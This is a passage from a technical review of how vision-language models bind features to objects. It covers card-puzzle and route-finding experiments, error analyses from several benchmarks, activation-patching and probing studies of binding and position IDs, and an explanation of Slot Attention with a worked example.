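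The researchers tested eight models: Qwen2.5-VL with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. They first showed each model one card at a time and asked for all six attributes. This task tests feature assignment as well as reading, because a model that attached one item's cost to another would fail. Seven models read all 8,000 cards perfectly, and InternVL3 missed one. But when Gemma-3-27B had to choose from eight cards, it made a valid selection only 19.75% of the time.

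A single card is easier to read than a full grid, so Dai and colleagues asked four of the models the same reading questions with the whole grid in view. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read every attribute of every card correctly in 362 of the 400 eight-card grids, or 90.5%. It made a valid selection on 21 of those 362 grids, or 5.8%. InternVL3 read 389 grids perfectly and made a valid selection on 13.4% of them. LLaVA-OneVision read only eight grids perfectly, too few to judge its selections.

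Compounding errors on individual cards explain the reading scores well. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read 98.8% of the cards in these grids correctly, and 0.988⁸ is about 91%, almost exactly the share of grids it read perfectly. Compounding doesn't explain the selections, because misreading could have caused at most 9.5% of them to fail and 94% were wrong. Misreading seems to have hardly mattered. On the 38 grids where the model got some attribute wrong, it still made two valid selections (5.3%), close to its overall rate of about 6%. Gemma-3-4B misread far more grids, but it also made valid selections about as often on those it misread (10.1%) as on those it didn't (10.6%).

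The scores fall steeply as cards are added, but so does the chance of a lucky guess.

| Cards | Possible selections | Guessing | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 99.75% | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 25% | 53.0% | 70.5% |
| 6 | 20 | 5% | 18.0% | 33.75% |
| 8 | 56 | 1.8% | 5.75% | 19.75% |

With two cards there is only one possible selection, so the near-perfect scores in the first row show little except that the models followed the format. With eight cards, Gemma's 19.75% is what a model would score by narrowing the 56 possible selections to about five and guessing. The models use the facts, but not well enough to find the one selection that meets every condition.

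### Finding the cards or checking the conditions

Dai and colleagues tested whether the models could read a card when asked about it by name but could not find the right cards in the grid by themselves. They gave four models the same grids with the same correct items, but told them what to look for, such as the card with a cost of 13. With eight cards, Qwen2.5-VL-7B found all three items 97.5% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 97.25%, but they scored 12.25% and 12.5% at choosing a valid set. The two smallest models scored 85.25% and 65.75% at finding the cards, still far better than at choosing them.

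The researchers also removed some of the conditions. The table gives the results for eight cards. The guessing column comes from their counts of how many of the 56 selections remain valid when only some conditions apply.

| Conditions that apply | Guessing | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and type | 65% | 90.3% | 95.3% | 91.0% | 95.8% |
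| Cost and weight limits | 27% | 39.3% | 49.5% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| Compatibility | 6% | 11.8% | 29.8% | 14.0% | 48.0% |
| All of them | 1.8% | 6.0% | 13.3% | 11.8% | 14.3% |

The high scores for colour and type are less impressive than they look, since a random selection meets those conditions about two times in three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read the compatibility list correctly on 98.9% of the cards in these grids, but it did only about twice as well as chance when the only condition was to find three mutually compatible items. So the difficulty already appears when the model has to compare facts from different cards, even with only one kind of condition to meet.

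A second task, finding the cheapest route through a network, gave a similar result. Each card showed one link, with its start, end and cost, and the model had to find the cheapest path from point A to point H. When shown one card at a time, the four models read all 16,000 link cards correctly. They found the cheapest path 94% to 99.75% of the time with four cards in the picture, but 13.25% to 42.5% of the time with sixteen, although the correct path always had three links.

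Two clues made this task easier than it seems. Every link on the correct path cost between 1 and 4, and every other link cost more than the whole path, so the three lowest-cost cards always gave the answer. The correct links were also numbered 01 to 03. The models failed despite these clues, but they had not been told about them. Dai and colleagues report the same gap in a stricter version that removed the clues and used the full picture for the reading questions too.

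### The same puzzles as text

Dai and colleagues also gave the models every puzzle with the cards' contents written out, so that there was nothing to perceive. On eight-card puzzles, seven of the eight models did better with text than with the picture, but the best text score, by Gemma-3-27B, was only 33.5%. Gemma-3-12B did slightly worse with text.

Giving the models the cards as text removed only some of the errors, which suggests that misread or misassigned features were not the only cause of the bad selections. InternVL3 is the most informative case because it read 97% of the eight-card grids without a mistake, yet its score rose from 14% with the picture to 32.5% with text. Something about working from a picture made the puzzle harder, even when the model could read the picture correctly.

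Most of the difficulty remained with text, which supports the claim that it is separate from binding. It also means the gap has less to do with vision. Choosing three compatible items within a budget is a small search problem, and language models have trouble combining facts in text too. In 2022 Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 models often answered two linked questions correctly but failed when one question combined them. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirms this on newer models. In one of its tasks, a model may fail to give the birth year of a book's author even if it knows who wrote the book and when that person was born.

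The number of steps in a search could produce the gap by itself. Suppose a model checked all 56 selections, judged each one correctly 95% of the time, and gave a wrong answer if it made any mistake. It would succeed in 0.95⁵⁶ of cases, or about 6%. No model checked selections this way, and the match with Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score is a coincidence. Dai and colleagues' results rule out compounded reading errors as the main cause of the gap, but errors could still compound in the reasoning that follows.

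### What the hidden states contain

A model might compute the solution internally but fail to output it. To look for signs of this, Dai and colleagues trained linear probes on the vector at the last position of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. Some probes predicted whether a given card belonged to the valid selection, and others predicted whether the model would answer correctly.

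They scored the probes by AUC. For the first kind, AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a puzzle in which the card belongs to the solution above one in which it doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. With eight cards in a picture, the first kind averaged 0.69 to 0.73 across the four models, while the probes for correct answers reached only 0.52 to 0.61. The vector therefore contains some information about the solution. However, the AUC varied widely by card. It was between 0.81 and 0.93 for the first card and between 0.6 and 0.75 for most of the others.

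That is weak evidence of a hidden solution. A cheap card with a long compatibility list is more likely to belong to the valid set, so a probe could beat chance using that card's attributes alone, even if the model had not compared any cards. Predictions this uncertain would also rarely identify all three correct items. Dai and colleagues make a similar point and do not claim that the models had already solved the puzzles.

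They then tried to repair wrong answers by replacing internal vectors. For each puzzle, they made an altered copy in which one wrong card looked tempting because it was cheap, light and of the required colour, but was still incompatible with the others. The valid selection stayed the same. They kept the pairs in which the model solved the original and failed the altered copy. While the model worked on the altered copy, they overwrote its vectors at one layer with those from the original. As a control, they used vectors from an unrelated puzzle.

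In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with four cards, replacing the vectors at the first layer corrected 96% of the errors, and the control corrected none. This is expected because replacing all of them at that layer amounts to giving the model the original puzzle. The replacement still corrected 88% of the errors at layer 24 of 36, but only 3% at layer 27. By then the model has probably extracted the relevant information from the prompt, so changing the prompt's vectors comes too late to affect its choice.

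In early layers, replacing only the vectors of the image tokens was enough. By layer 24, replacing the vectors of either the image tokens or the other tokens alone corrected between a third and a half of the errors, and replacing both corrected many more. This fits the idea that information from the image spreads to the text positions in later layers.

The choice of puzzles limits what the replacement can show about the integration gap. The replacement repaired errors that a tempting card had caused in puzzles the model could otherwise solve. With eight cards, Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved only 131 of the first 3,000 original puzzles, so the experiment left out the failures that make up nearly all of the gap. The other models' eight-card groups had only 6 to 13 pairs each.

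### Writing before answering

The prompts in the main experiments told the models to return only the chosen items in a fixed format, so the models had to solve the puzzle without writing down any steps. That is a severe restriction for a task that most people would do with pencil and paper, though the study had no human participants for comparison. Dai and colleagues also ran several tests in which models could write first.

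In one test, the model first copied out the contents of all the cards and then chose from its own list. With eight cards, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 10.5% this way, almost the same as the 11.75% it scored when answering directly. The researchers then gave the same lists, along with the conditions in machine-readable form, to an ordinary program that tried every combination. The program found the valid selection for 96.75% of the puzzles. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B's lists, the model scored 5.25% and the program scored 92.25%.

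This comparison answers an objection to the reading test, which Dai and colleagues acknowledge. A model that reads a card correctly when asked about it may not represent the card correctly while solving the puzzle, because the two questions set off separate computations. But here the model's own output contained the correct facts as text, and it still chose badly. The program didn't need a perfect copy of the grid, because many copying mistakes concerned cards that didn't affect the solution. Gemma-3-12B copied every field correctly for only 61.5% of the eight-card grids, but the program solved 89.5% of them. The method failed with Gemma-3-4B, which usually left some cards off its list.

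The result changes when a model can reason as well as copy. Dai and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a newer model, on 195 eight-card puzzles. It made a valid selection 5.6% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 48.2% of the time when it could first work through the cards and conditions in writing. Reasoning corrected 89 wrong answers and made 6 correct answers wrong.

The researchers conclude that a sizeable gap remains, since 51.8% of the selections were still invalid, but their data suggest a smaller one. Only 104 of the 195 reasoning runs ended with an answer in the required format, and 94 of those 104 (90%) were valid. In the other 91 runs the model gave no usable answer, which counted as a failure. The 90% figure is probably too generous, because the puzzles the model finished may have been easier than the rest. Still, most of the remaining failures were missing answers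 rather than bad combinations. A sister model trained to reason at length produced one valid answer in 195 puzzles, but it used up its token allowance on every run, so its score mostly reflects that limit.

Of the variations Dai and colleagues tried within a model, reasoning in words and handing the search to a program helped most. The integration gap may therefore arise partly from making a model answer at once, which would overlap with the view that models lack step-by-step processing. However, cards suit reasoning in words particularly well, because each has a name, such as Item A, that the model can refer to. Budny and colleagues found that reasoning brought no improvement with overlapping shapes of one colour. The eight models in the main study were also mid-sized and not the newest, so their exact scores are weak evidence of how the strongest current systems perform.

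Other researchers use "integration gap" for different quantities. In *DISSECT*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested models on 12,000 chemistry and biology questions with diagrams. Each model first answered from the picture, then described the picture and answered from its own description without seeing the picture again. Their gap is the second score minus the first. It was positive for every open model, averaging 7.8 points in chemistry and 5.7 in biology, and close to zero for the three commercial models. Kukreja and colleagues infer that the open models see what matters in a diagram but don't use it when they answer directly. However, part of the gain may come from the extra round of writing in the second method.

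Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, tested whether models recognise a detail less reliably when it appears in a long caption than on its own. For the CLIP model they used as a baseline, the loss was only about 2%. Dai and colleagues instead measured how often a model that knows all the facts finds an answer that fits them together.

### What goes wrong on ordinary benchmarks

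Dai and colleagues made reading as easy as they could, so that any remaining failures must have another cause. But on pictures people actually ask about, misreading seems to be the most common problem.

In *HopChain*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the errors of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a much larger model, as it wrote out long chains of reasoning on 24 benchmarks of mathematics, photographs, documents and video. They drew 20 wrong answers at random from each benchmark, and annotators compared each one with the correct answer and assigned it a single main cause. Perception errors were the most common, followed by reasoning errors, with fewer errors from missing knowledge and hallucination.

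In one of their examples, the model had to find the total number of dots on five ladybirds. It counted one dot too many on three of them, added its five numbers correctly and answered 22 instead of 19, which is a simple case of compounding. In another example, the model correctly described the positions of a blue car in three pictures but concluded that the car was leaving a parking space, when it was reversing into one. That error is closer to the integration gap, since the model had all the facts right.

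Wang and colleagues gave the model further training on questions with many linked steps. The errors this training corrected had about the same mix of causes as the model's original errors, so the training didn't improve only perception or only reasoning.

*PerceptionComp* (2026) tests models on 1,114 multiple-choice questions about 279 busy videos. Each question combines several conditions that a viewer must check at different moments. The researchers split the questions into these steps and compared the answers of Google's Gemini 3 models with an expert's solution to find the first step where a model went wrong. The first error came at step one in 5% of failures, step two in 20%, step three in 40%, step four in 25% and a later step in 10%. Experts attributed 60% of the failures at the middle steps to spatial conditions, such as which object was behind another.

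If errors simply compounded, with the same chance of error at every step, the first error would fall most often on step one and less often on each later step, because fewer chains would still be intact. With an error rate of 20%, 20% of all chains would first go wrong at step one, 16% at step two and 13% at step three. The peak at step three means that later steps are harder. This may be because the model has to carry earlier results forward, which would be a weakness in combining facts. Another possible reason is that the question writers put the easiest condition first, such as finding a landmark.

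The exact percentages are uncertain. In a separate analysis of Gemini 3 Pro in the same paper, the most errors occur at steps two and three and far fewer at four and five. The paper attributes the drop to the small number of questions with more than four steps. The analysis sorts the errors into five causes. The most common is spatial misunderstanding, and only incomplete reasoning covers answers that ignore a condition or contradict themselves.

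Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, classified many more errors, 8,573 in all, from a test of things people infer at a glance, such as whether a car will fit between two others. They attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferences about what the picture doesn't show, and only 5% to reasoning, where a model had the right facts but failed to combine them. This last category is the closest to the integration gap, but it is small partly because they excluded questions that need calculation or specialist knowledge, so few of their questions resemble the card puzzles.

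The error breakdowns differ because the teams used different tests and drew the line between seeing and reasoning differently. None of the breakdowns has a separate category for binding errors. Attaching a colour to the wrong person will usually count as a perception error, along with misreading a number or overlooking an object, so a large share of perception errors doesn't mean a large share of binding errors.

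Assigning each wrong answer one main cause also tends to understate failures of combination. If a model misreads a chart and would have drawn the wrong conclusion even from the right numbers, annotators will usually record only the misreading. The share of perception errors is therefore closer to an upper limit on what perfect perception would fix. *ThinkWise* (2026) describes a training method that reduced perception errors by 8.4% in samples of 200 wrong answers per model, while the shares of reasoning and calculation errors rose. Because the sample size was fixed, those shares had to rise as perception errors fell, so the increase doesn't show that the model had become worse at reasoning. But as a model's perception improves, a larger share of its remaining errors are ones that better perception can't correct.

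## Where binding happens and fails inside a vision-language model

When a VLM gives the wrong colour for a square, the mistake may come from the vision encoder, the adapter or the language model. Probes on encoders suggest that the patch tokens usually hold the right pairings in simple scenes, but the probes can't show what the language model does with those pairings. In open models, researchers can test this by editing the internal vectors and seeing how the answer changes. They usually use activation patching, which copies vectors from one run of a model into another, as Dai and colleagues did with the card puzzles.

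### How language models bind facts in text

Binding is also necessary without images. Suppose a prompt states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. The model has to keep Bob together with Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that language models add a kind of label, a "binding ID", to the vectors of things that belong together. For the k-th pair, the two vectors are roughly

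name: f(name) + b(k)

country: g(country) + c(k)

The first term represents the content, and the second is the ID, which depends only on k. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose ID matches Bob's.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the IDs. They averaged the difference between the vectors of second and first countries over many prompts, which cancels the content and leaves Δ = c(2) − c(1). They then added Δ to France's vector and subtracted it from Thailand's:

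France: g(France) + c(1) + Δ = g(France) + c(2)

Thailand: g(Thailand) + c(2) − Δ = g(Thailand) + c(1)

The prompt's text is unchanged, but Alice's ID now matches Thailand's, so the model should place Alice in Bangkok. In LLaMA-30B, the share of answers that agreed with the prompt fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the names' IDs instead had the same effect. Swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%, because Alice's ID matched France's again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

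The IDs seem to be general labels. With three pairs per prompt, IDs taken from a task about coloured shapes let the model answer 71% of the questions about capitals correctly, compared with 88% for the capitals task's own IDs and 33% for guessing. When two IDs were too similar, the model could no longer tell the pairs apart, so IDs can interfere with each other, as features can.

The mechanism was more reliable in larger models, but Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task that used a different one. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models, reports that retrieval by position works well for items near the start or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle, where two other mechanisms help.

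### Do images and words share IDs?

In the 2025 workshop paper *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi looked for the same mechanism in a VLM, LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Each picture showed two solids, such as a green sphere and a red cube. The text stated that the green object contained item P and the red object item I, and the question was which item the sphere contained. The text didn't specify which object was the sphere and the picture didn't show the items, so the model had to link the two.

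The researchers estimated the IDs by averaging, as Feng and Steinhardt had, and swapped them between the image tokens of the two solids. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0% for one solid and 5% for the other. Swapping the IDs of the item letters had the same effect, and swapping both sets restored accuracy to 100% and 95%. Swapping the IDs of the colour words had no effect. By the end of the text, the letter P apparently had the same ID as the sphere's image tokens, so the model no longer needed the word "green" to link them.

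The experiment doesn't show what the ID on the image tokens consists of. In a language model, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so image tokens that come before the text can't receive an ID from it. The solids were also always in the same two places. The simplest explanation is that the ID encodes where an object is.

### From a description to a place to a feature

*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) found evidence for such a code in Qwen2-VL-7B. The conference version (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to seven open models from the Qwen and LLaVA families, with up to 32 billion parameters.

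Their main task was to complete a caption. If a picture contains an orange triangle and a purple triangle, and the caption so far is "There is an orange triangle and a", the model should continue with "purple triangle". In Qwen2-VL, this happens in three stages:

1. At the words "orange triangle", heads in layers 12 to 16 match the description to the image and retrieve the object's place, which the researchers call a position ID. These are the ID retrieval heads.
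2. At the last word before the answer, ID selection heads in layers 18 and 19 compute the place of the object that the caption hasn't mentioned yet.
3. Feature retrieval heads in layers 20 to 27 use this place as a query, attend to the patches there and return the object's colour and shape.

The vectors at the last word fit this sequence. In layer 19 they clustered by the missing object's position, regardless of its colour and shape, but by layer 27 they clustered by colour and shape, regardless of position.

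To find the heads responsible, the researchers patched in outputs from a second picture in which the triangles had changed places. The caption and the correct answer were the same for both pictures, so copying information about colour or shape should make no difference. Copying a place should direct the model to the wrong triangle and make it repeat "orange". They scored each head by

s = [M*(orange) − M*(purple)] − [M(orange) − M(purple)]

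where M is the model's score for a word before patching and M* its score afterwards. For the feature retrieval heads, the second picture instead had a pink triangle in place of the purple one, and the expected answer was "pink".

They then edited the position IDs directly. In realistic renderings of two coloured animals, they subtracted the average ID for one side and added the ID for the other. The models then gave the colour of the wrong animal in more than 79% of cases, for all three kinds of head and all seven models. This figure is a best case, because they tried many strengths and numbers of heads and reported the most effective.

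A more specific test used four shapes in a two-by-two grid. The researchers swapped only the position part of the keys between two objects' patches, then asked Qwen2-VL-7B for the colour of one of the objects. When they edited layers 21 to 28, the model gave the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time, and it did so far less often when they edited earlier layers. Position therefore controls which patches the model reads. In this scheme, the language model finds "purple" and "triangle" at the same place, so it does not have to join them itself. Similarly, in Treisman and Gelade's theory of human vision, attention joins the features at one location.

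In the Qwen models, the IDs mostly encode an object's position relative to the other objects, such as the lower right of a group of four, rather than its position in the whole image. This distinction was less clear in the LLaVA models.

The same heads also matter for counting. Disabling the 250 highest-scoring of the 2,560 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-32B reduced its counting accuracy to zero, while disabling the 500 lowest-scoring heads left it near 70%. But heads with large effects on one visual task may be necessary for many others, so the result doesn't show that counting depends on binding in particular.

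### Keeping track of several objects

*How VLMs Plan What's Next*, by Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), examines how a model works through several objects. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B on strips of panels, where each panel held a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as which letter was inside the star. Like Assouel and colleagues, they found that the model first turns the description into a location and later reads the answer there. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) also finds a small set of attention heads that link descriptions to image regions.

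In Qwen3-VL-8B, 16 of the 1,152 attention heads do most of the matching at the word "star". Replacing their outputs with those from another run changed the answer to the panel that was correct in that run in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads from the same layers. Another 16 heads move the location information to the position where the answer begins, and 32 more use it to retrieve the letter.

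If several panels contain a star, the model has to keep track of its progress as it lists their letters. Gandikota and colleagues tested whether it records how many letters it has written, which panels it has finished, or how far along the strip it has got. They took the vector at the last comma from a run that had listed the letters in panels 2 and 4, and copied it into a run that had written nothing yet, where the correct panels were 1, 2, 3 and 6. A count of two would make the model skip two answers and continue with panel 3, while a list of finished panels would make it start with panel 1. In 98.4% of cases it gave the letter in panel 6, the first correct panel after panel 4, so the model had recorded how far along the strip it was.

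The model works this out again after each answer by finding where the letter it has just written appears in the image. Blocking the comma's attention to that letter made the model write the same letter again 67.8% of the time. In photographs, blocking its attention to the object it had just described made the model name that object again 79.6% of the time.

These findings qualify the view that VLMs lack step-by-step visual attention. Qwen3-VL moves from one object to the next and tracks its position in the image, but it does so by writing each answer, which fits Budny and colleagues' point that the steps depend on words. Overlapping shapes may cause a further problem, because one location can belong to two objects.

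### Tracing errors to the lookup

Assouel and colleagues studied binding errors by comparing two kinds of scene in the caption task. In one, no two objects shared a colour or a shape. In the other, the objects covered every combination of a few colours and shapes, such as nine objects made from three colours and three shapes. Accuracy was much lower when objects shared features. The models' vectors also encoded the objects' positions less accurately, both at the words of the caption and at the point where the models select the next object.

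To test whether the poor position IDs caused the errors, the researchers averaged the ID selection heads' outputs for each position across correct trials with distinct objects. In trials where objects shared features, they then replaced the heads' outputs with the average for the missing object's position.

| Model | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, IDs replaced | Share of the gap closed |
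|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

In the 2025 version, Assouel and colleagues replaced the whole vector at layer 18 of Qwen2-VL-7B. Accuracy rose from 89% to 94% with nine objects and from 59% to 70% with sixteen. When the objects were distinct, accuracy was 99% with nine and 79% with sixteen.

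Replacing the IDs helped every model, so poor position IDs cause some of the errors. But the replacement gives the model the missing object's location, which is most of the task, and at least half of the gap remained in the four models in the table. The inserted average may be a poor substitute for a correct ID, or the model may also fail when it reads the features at the right place.

The errors are also not binding errors in the strict sense. When the nine objects include every combination of three colours and three shapes, a model that mixes up the features of two objects still describes something in the picture. Any wrong answer is an object the caption has already listed, unless it includes a colour or shape that isn't in the picture. When all the features are distinct, the model doesn't need to bind, because only one colour and one shape are missing from the caption. The comparison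 therefore mainly tests linking.

Shared features could plausibly disrupt this step. In the grid of nine, a red square shares its colour with two other objects and its shape with two more. If a head looking for the red square spreads its attention over all five, its output mixes the positions of all five. In 2025 Assouel and colleagues wrote that they did not know why the position IDs got worse. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) later reported that in a search task, attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. This supports the idea that shared features cause interference, and suggests that it occurs when the language model looks up an object by its features.

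### Where the sense of place comes from

The language model may do the lookup, but it needs information about where things are. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed models three coloured squares in a row or column and asked for the colour of the square on a given side of another. They traced most of the location information to the vision encoder.

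The squares' own tokens weren't enough to carry their order. When the researchers replaced the tokens of the left and right squares with those from another image, the answer didn't reliably change. When they also replaced the tokens of the background strips around the squares, the model gave the colour of the square on the opposite side. So the encoder spreads information about an object's position over the empty background near it. Removing this information lowered accuracy substantially, but accuracy stayed above chance because the language model built a weaker version of the order in its middle layers.

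This seems to conflict with Assouel and colleagues' finding that editing only the objects' patches is enough to redirect a model. The experiments differ in several ways. Assouel and colleagues mostly asked about an object by its shape, while Cui and colleagues asked about its position relative to another object. Assouel and colleagues also added an amplified difference to the keys, whereas Cui and colleagues replaced whole token vectors. It isn't clear which of these matters.

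Cui and colleagues also tried to repair errors on photographs by strengthening the encoder's signal. They trained probes to recognise an object's place in the order, then added the probes' directions to every image token. On questions about which object was to the left of or above another, accuracy rose from 60% to 82% for Qwen2-VL-2B and from 53% to 72% for Gemma 3 4B. Adding random directions instead raised accuracy to only 65% and 57%. These results are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the signal strength separately for each question, but the gains persisted when they chose it on one set of questions and tested it on another.

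In these cases, the image tokens encoded where the objects were, but the signal was too weak for the language model to use reliably. It makes little sense to attribute such an error to the encoder or the language model alone, since either a stronger signal or a language model more sensitive to it could prevent the error. However, the questions were about spatial relations, not which colour belongs to which shape.

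### Information that the language model doesn't decode

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton et al., 2024) compared the encoder with the full model more directly. Its benchmark, BlindTest, has seven tasks that are trivial for people, such as counting overlapping circles. Four leading commercial models of 2024 averaged 58% accuracy.

For two of the tasks, the researchers trained linear probes on patch features from two small open models, averaging the features over the whole image. One task was to tell whether two circles overlapped, and the other was to count how many times two lines crossed (zero, one or two). They trained separate probes on the features before and after the adapter.

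| | Phi-3.5, line crossings | Phi-3.5, circles | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, line crossings | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe before the adapter | 99.5% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe after the adapter | 99.6% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Full model | 33.1% | 73.2% | 37.8% | 83.6% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 50% | 33.3% | 50% |

The adapter lost almost no information, but Phi-3.5 counted line crossings no better than chance. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues conclude that the language models have the necessary information but fail to turn it into correct answers. They also found that LLaVA-OneVision did much better on some tasks with a 72-billion-parameter language model than with a 0.5-billion-parameter one, although both versions used the same vision encoder.

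The comparison is uneven because these probes, like the earlier ones, learned their tasks from thousands of labelled examples, while the full models had no such practice. A probe trained on nearly touching circles was also perfect on circles further apart, but one trained on circles further apart did poorly on the close ones. A language model trained mostly on clearly separated objects could fail for the same reason. Its weakness would then be a lack of suitable training examples rather than an inability to read the tokens.

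Neither task involves binding. The results show that a VLM can fail at a visual task even when its image tokens contain the answer, but not that this explains errors about colours and shapes.

### What the experiments settle, and what they don't for closed models

The evidence that binding happens and fails in the language model is stronger than for the encoder or the adapter. Editing a small set of the language model's heads changes which object the model reports, and correcting their outputs removes some errors in scenes where objects share features. The encoder supplies most of the information about where objects are, and strengthening that signal also prevents errors. There is little evidence that the adapter causes binding errors, but the only direct comparison before and after it covers two small models and two tasks that don't involve binding.

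None of the experiments locates the cause of most errors. Replacing position IDs left at least half of the gap unexplained in the models that Assouel and colleagues reported in 2026. Gandikota and colleagues encoded each image once and never edited the encoder, so their study can't show what the encoder contributes to errors. Most of the images showed well-separated objects on plain backgrounds, where the patch tokens are most likely to be correct. When objects overlap, the encoder may fail to group the patches, and the language model would then look in the right place but find the features of two objects.

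Outsiders can't run these experiments on closed models. The position scheme appears in several families of open models, at sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters, so it is plausible that commercial models use something similar. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues argue similarly that if the encoders of the smallest open models extract enough visual information, those of larger and commercial models probably do too. But a model can use the same scheme and still fail at a different stage, and it may have a different encoder or receive fewer image tokens per object.

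A model's answers alone rarely show at which stage binding failed. When Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues moved overlapping circles apart, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's counting accuracy rose from 66% to 100%. The encoder may have blurred neighbouring circles together, or the language model may have been unable to use their positions to tell them apart. The errors Campbell and colleagues found in commercial models when objects shared features are just as ambiguous. To determine which explanation is right, the companies would have to run the patching experiments on their own models or give researchers access to the internal vectors.

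## Whether binding has to be built into the network

Vision transformers and VLMs learn some binding without any component designed for it, but imperfectly, so many researchers have tried to build binding in. Some give the network a separate vector for each object. Others have its units synchronise to mark which features belong together. A third group keeps the architecture mostly unchanged and changes what the network has to learn.

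### How Slot Attention works

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn et al., 2020) introduced the best-known design. Its module turns the N patch vectors x_i from an image encoder into K slots s_j. Each slot is a vector that competes with the other slots to represent one object.

1. It draws the starting slots at random from one learned distribution.
2. It scores every patch against every slot: M_ij = k(x_i) · q(s_j) / √D, where k and q are learned linear maps and D is the length of the resulting vectors.
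3. It divides each patch among the slots with a softmax over the slots: a_ij = exp(M_ij) / Σ_l exp(M_il), where l runs over all slots.
4. Each slot takes a weighted mean of what it has won: u_j = Σ_i w_ij v(x_i), with w_ij = a_ij / Σ_l a_lj, where l now runs over all patches and v is another learned map.
5. A small recurrent network combines u_j with the old slot to make the new one, and the module returns to step 2. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds in training.

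The important difference from ordinary attention is in step 3. In ordinary attention, each query spreads its weight over the patches, so two queries can both attend to the red square and neither to the blue circle. In step 3, each patch is split among the slots in shares that add up to one, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others, and every patch is fully accounted for.

Suppose a picture has four patches. Patches 1 and 2 lie on a red square and hold the vector r + s (red plus square). Patches 3 and 4 lie on a blue circle and hold b + c. Take r, s, b and c to be perpendicular and of length one. Slot A happens to start a little closer to the square, at 0.6(r + s) + 0.4(b + c), and slot B starts with the proportions reversed. To keep the arithmetic short, leave out the recurrent network and let the score be twice the dot product. Patch 1 then scores 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 with slot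 A and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 with slot B, and the softmax gives slot A

e^2.4 / (e^2.4 + e^1.6) = 69%

of patches 1 and 2. By symmetry, it gets 31% of patches 3 and 4. The weighted mean makes slot A 0.69(r + s) + 0.31(b + c), so it is now more like the square than before and wins more of it in the next round.

| | Slot A's share of patches 1 and 2 | Slot A's share of patches 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 69% | 31% |
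| Round 2 | 82% | 18% |
| Round 3 | 93% | 7% |

Slot A ends up close to "red and square", and slot B to "blue and circle". A plain average of the four patches would be ½(r + s + b + c), which is the same for a picture of a blue square and a red circle. The slots distinguish the two pictures even though the features are fully reusable.

If both slots began with the same vector instead of random ones, each would get half of every patch in every round and they would never separate. The slots can separate two identical red squares because the encoder adds information about position to each patch.

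All slots share the same learned weights, so any slot can hold any object, and a user can add slots when a scene has more objects. This fits Greff and colleagues' requirement that a network keep objects separate and represent them all in the same format.

### From synthetic scenes to photographs

The algorithm doesn't guarantee that a slot will capture an object rather than, say, a corner of the picture. Locatello and colleagues encouraged slots to capture objects by training the network to reconstruct the picture. A decoder turned each slot separately into a picture and a mask, and the masks determined how much each slot contributed to each pixel. Training minimised the difference between the combined picture and the original, without using labels or outlines.

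The adjusted Rand index measures how closely the resulting masks match the true objects. It is 0% for a random grouping of pixels and 100% for a perfect one. Slot Attention scored 98.8% on rendered scenes of up to six solids, 91.3% on flat shapes and 99.5% on pieces like those in Tetris. The last score leaves out one of five training runs, in which the network cut the pictures into stripes. A network with ordinary layers instead of the competition scored 60.4%, 60.3% and 25.1%. Slot Attention still scored 98.5% on a greyscale version of the rendered scenes, so it did not depend on colour there. It scored only 69.4% on white shapes against a black background.

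Locatello and colleagues expected Slot Attention to have trouble with textured objects and complicated backgrounds, and it did. In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) tested it on synthetic scenes with realistic 3D-scanned objects. It did about as well as cutting the picture into regular blocks. They think pixels are the wrong thing to reconstruct, because a network can quickly reduce its error by matching colours without finding where one object ends.

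Their system, DINOSAUR, reconstructs the patch vectors of a pretrained vision transformer instead. If h holds those vectors and z the slots, the loss is

‖Decoder(z) − h‖²

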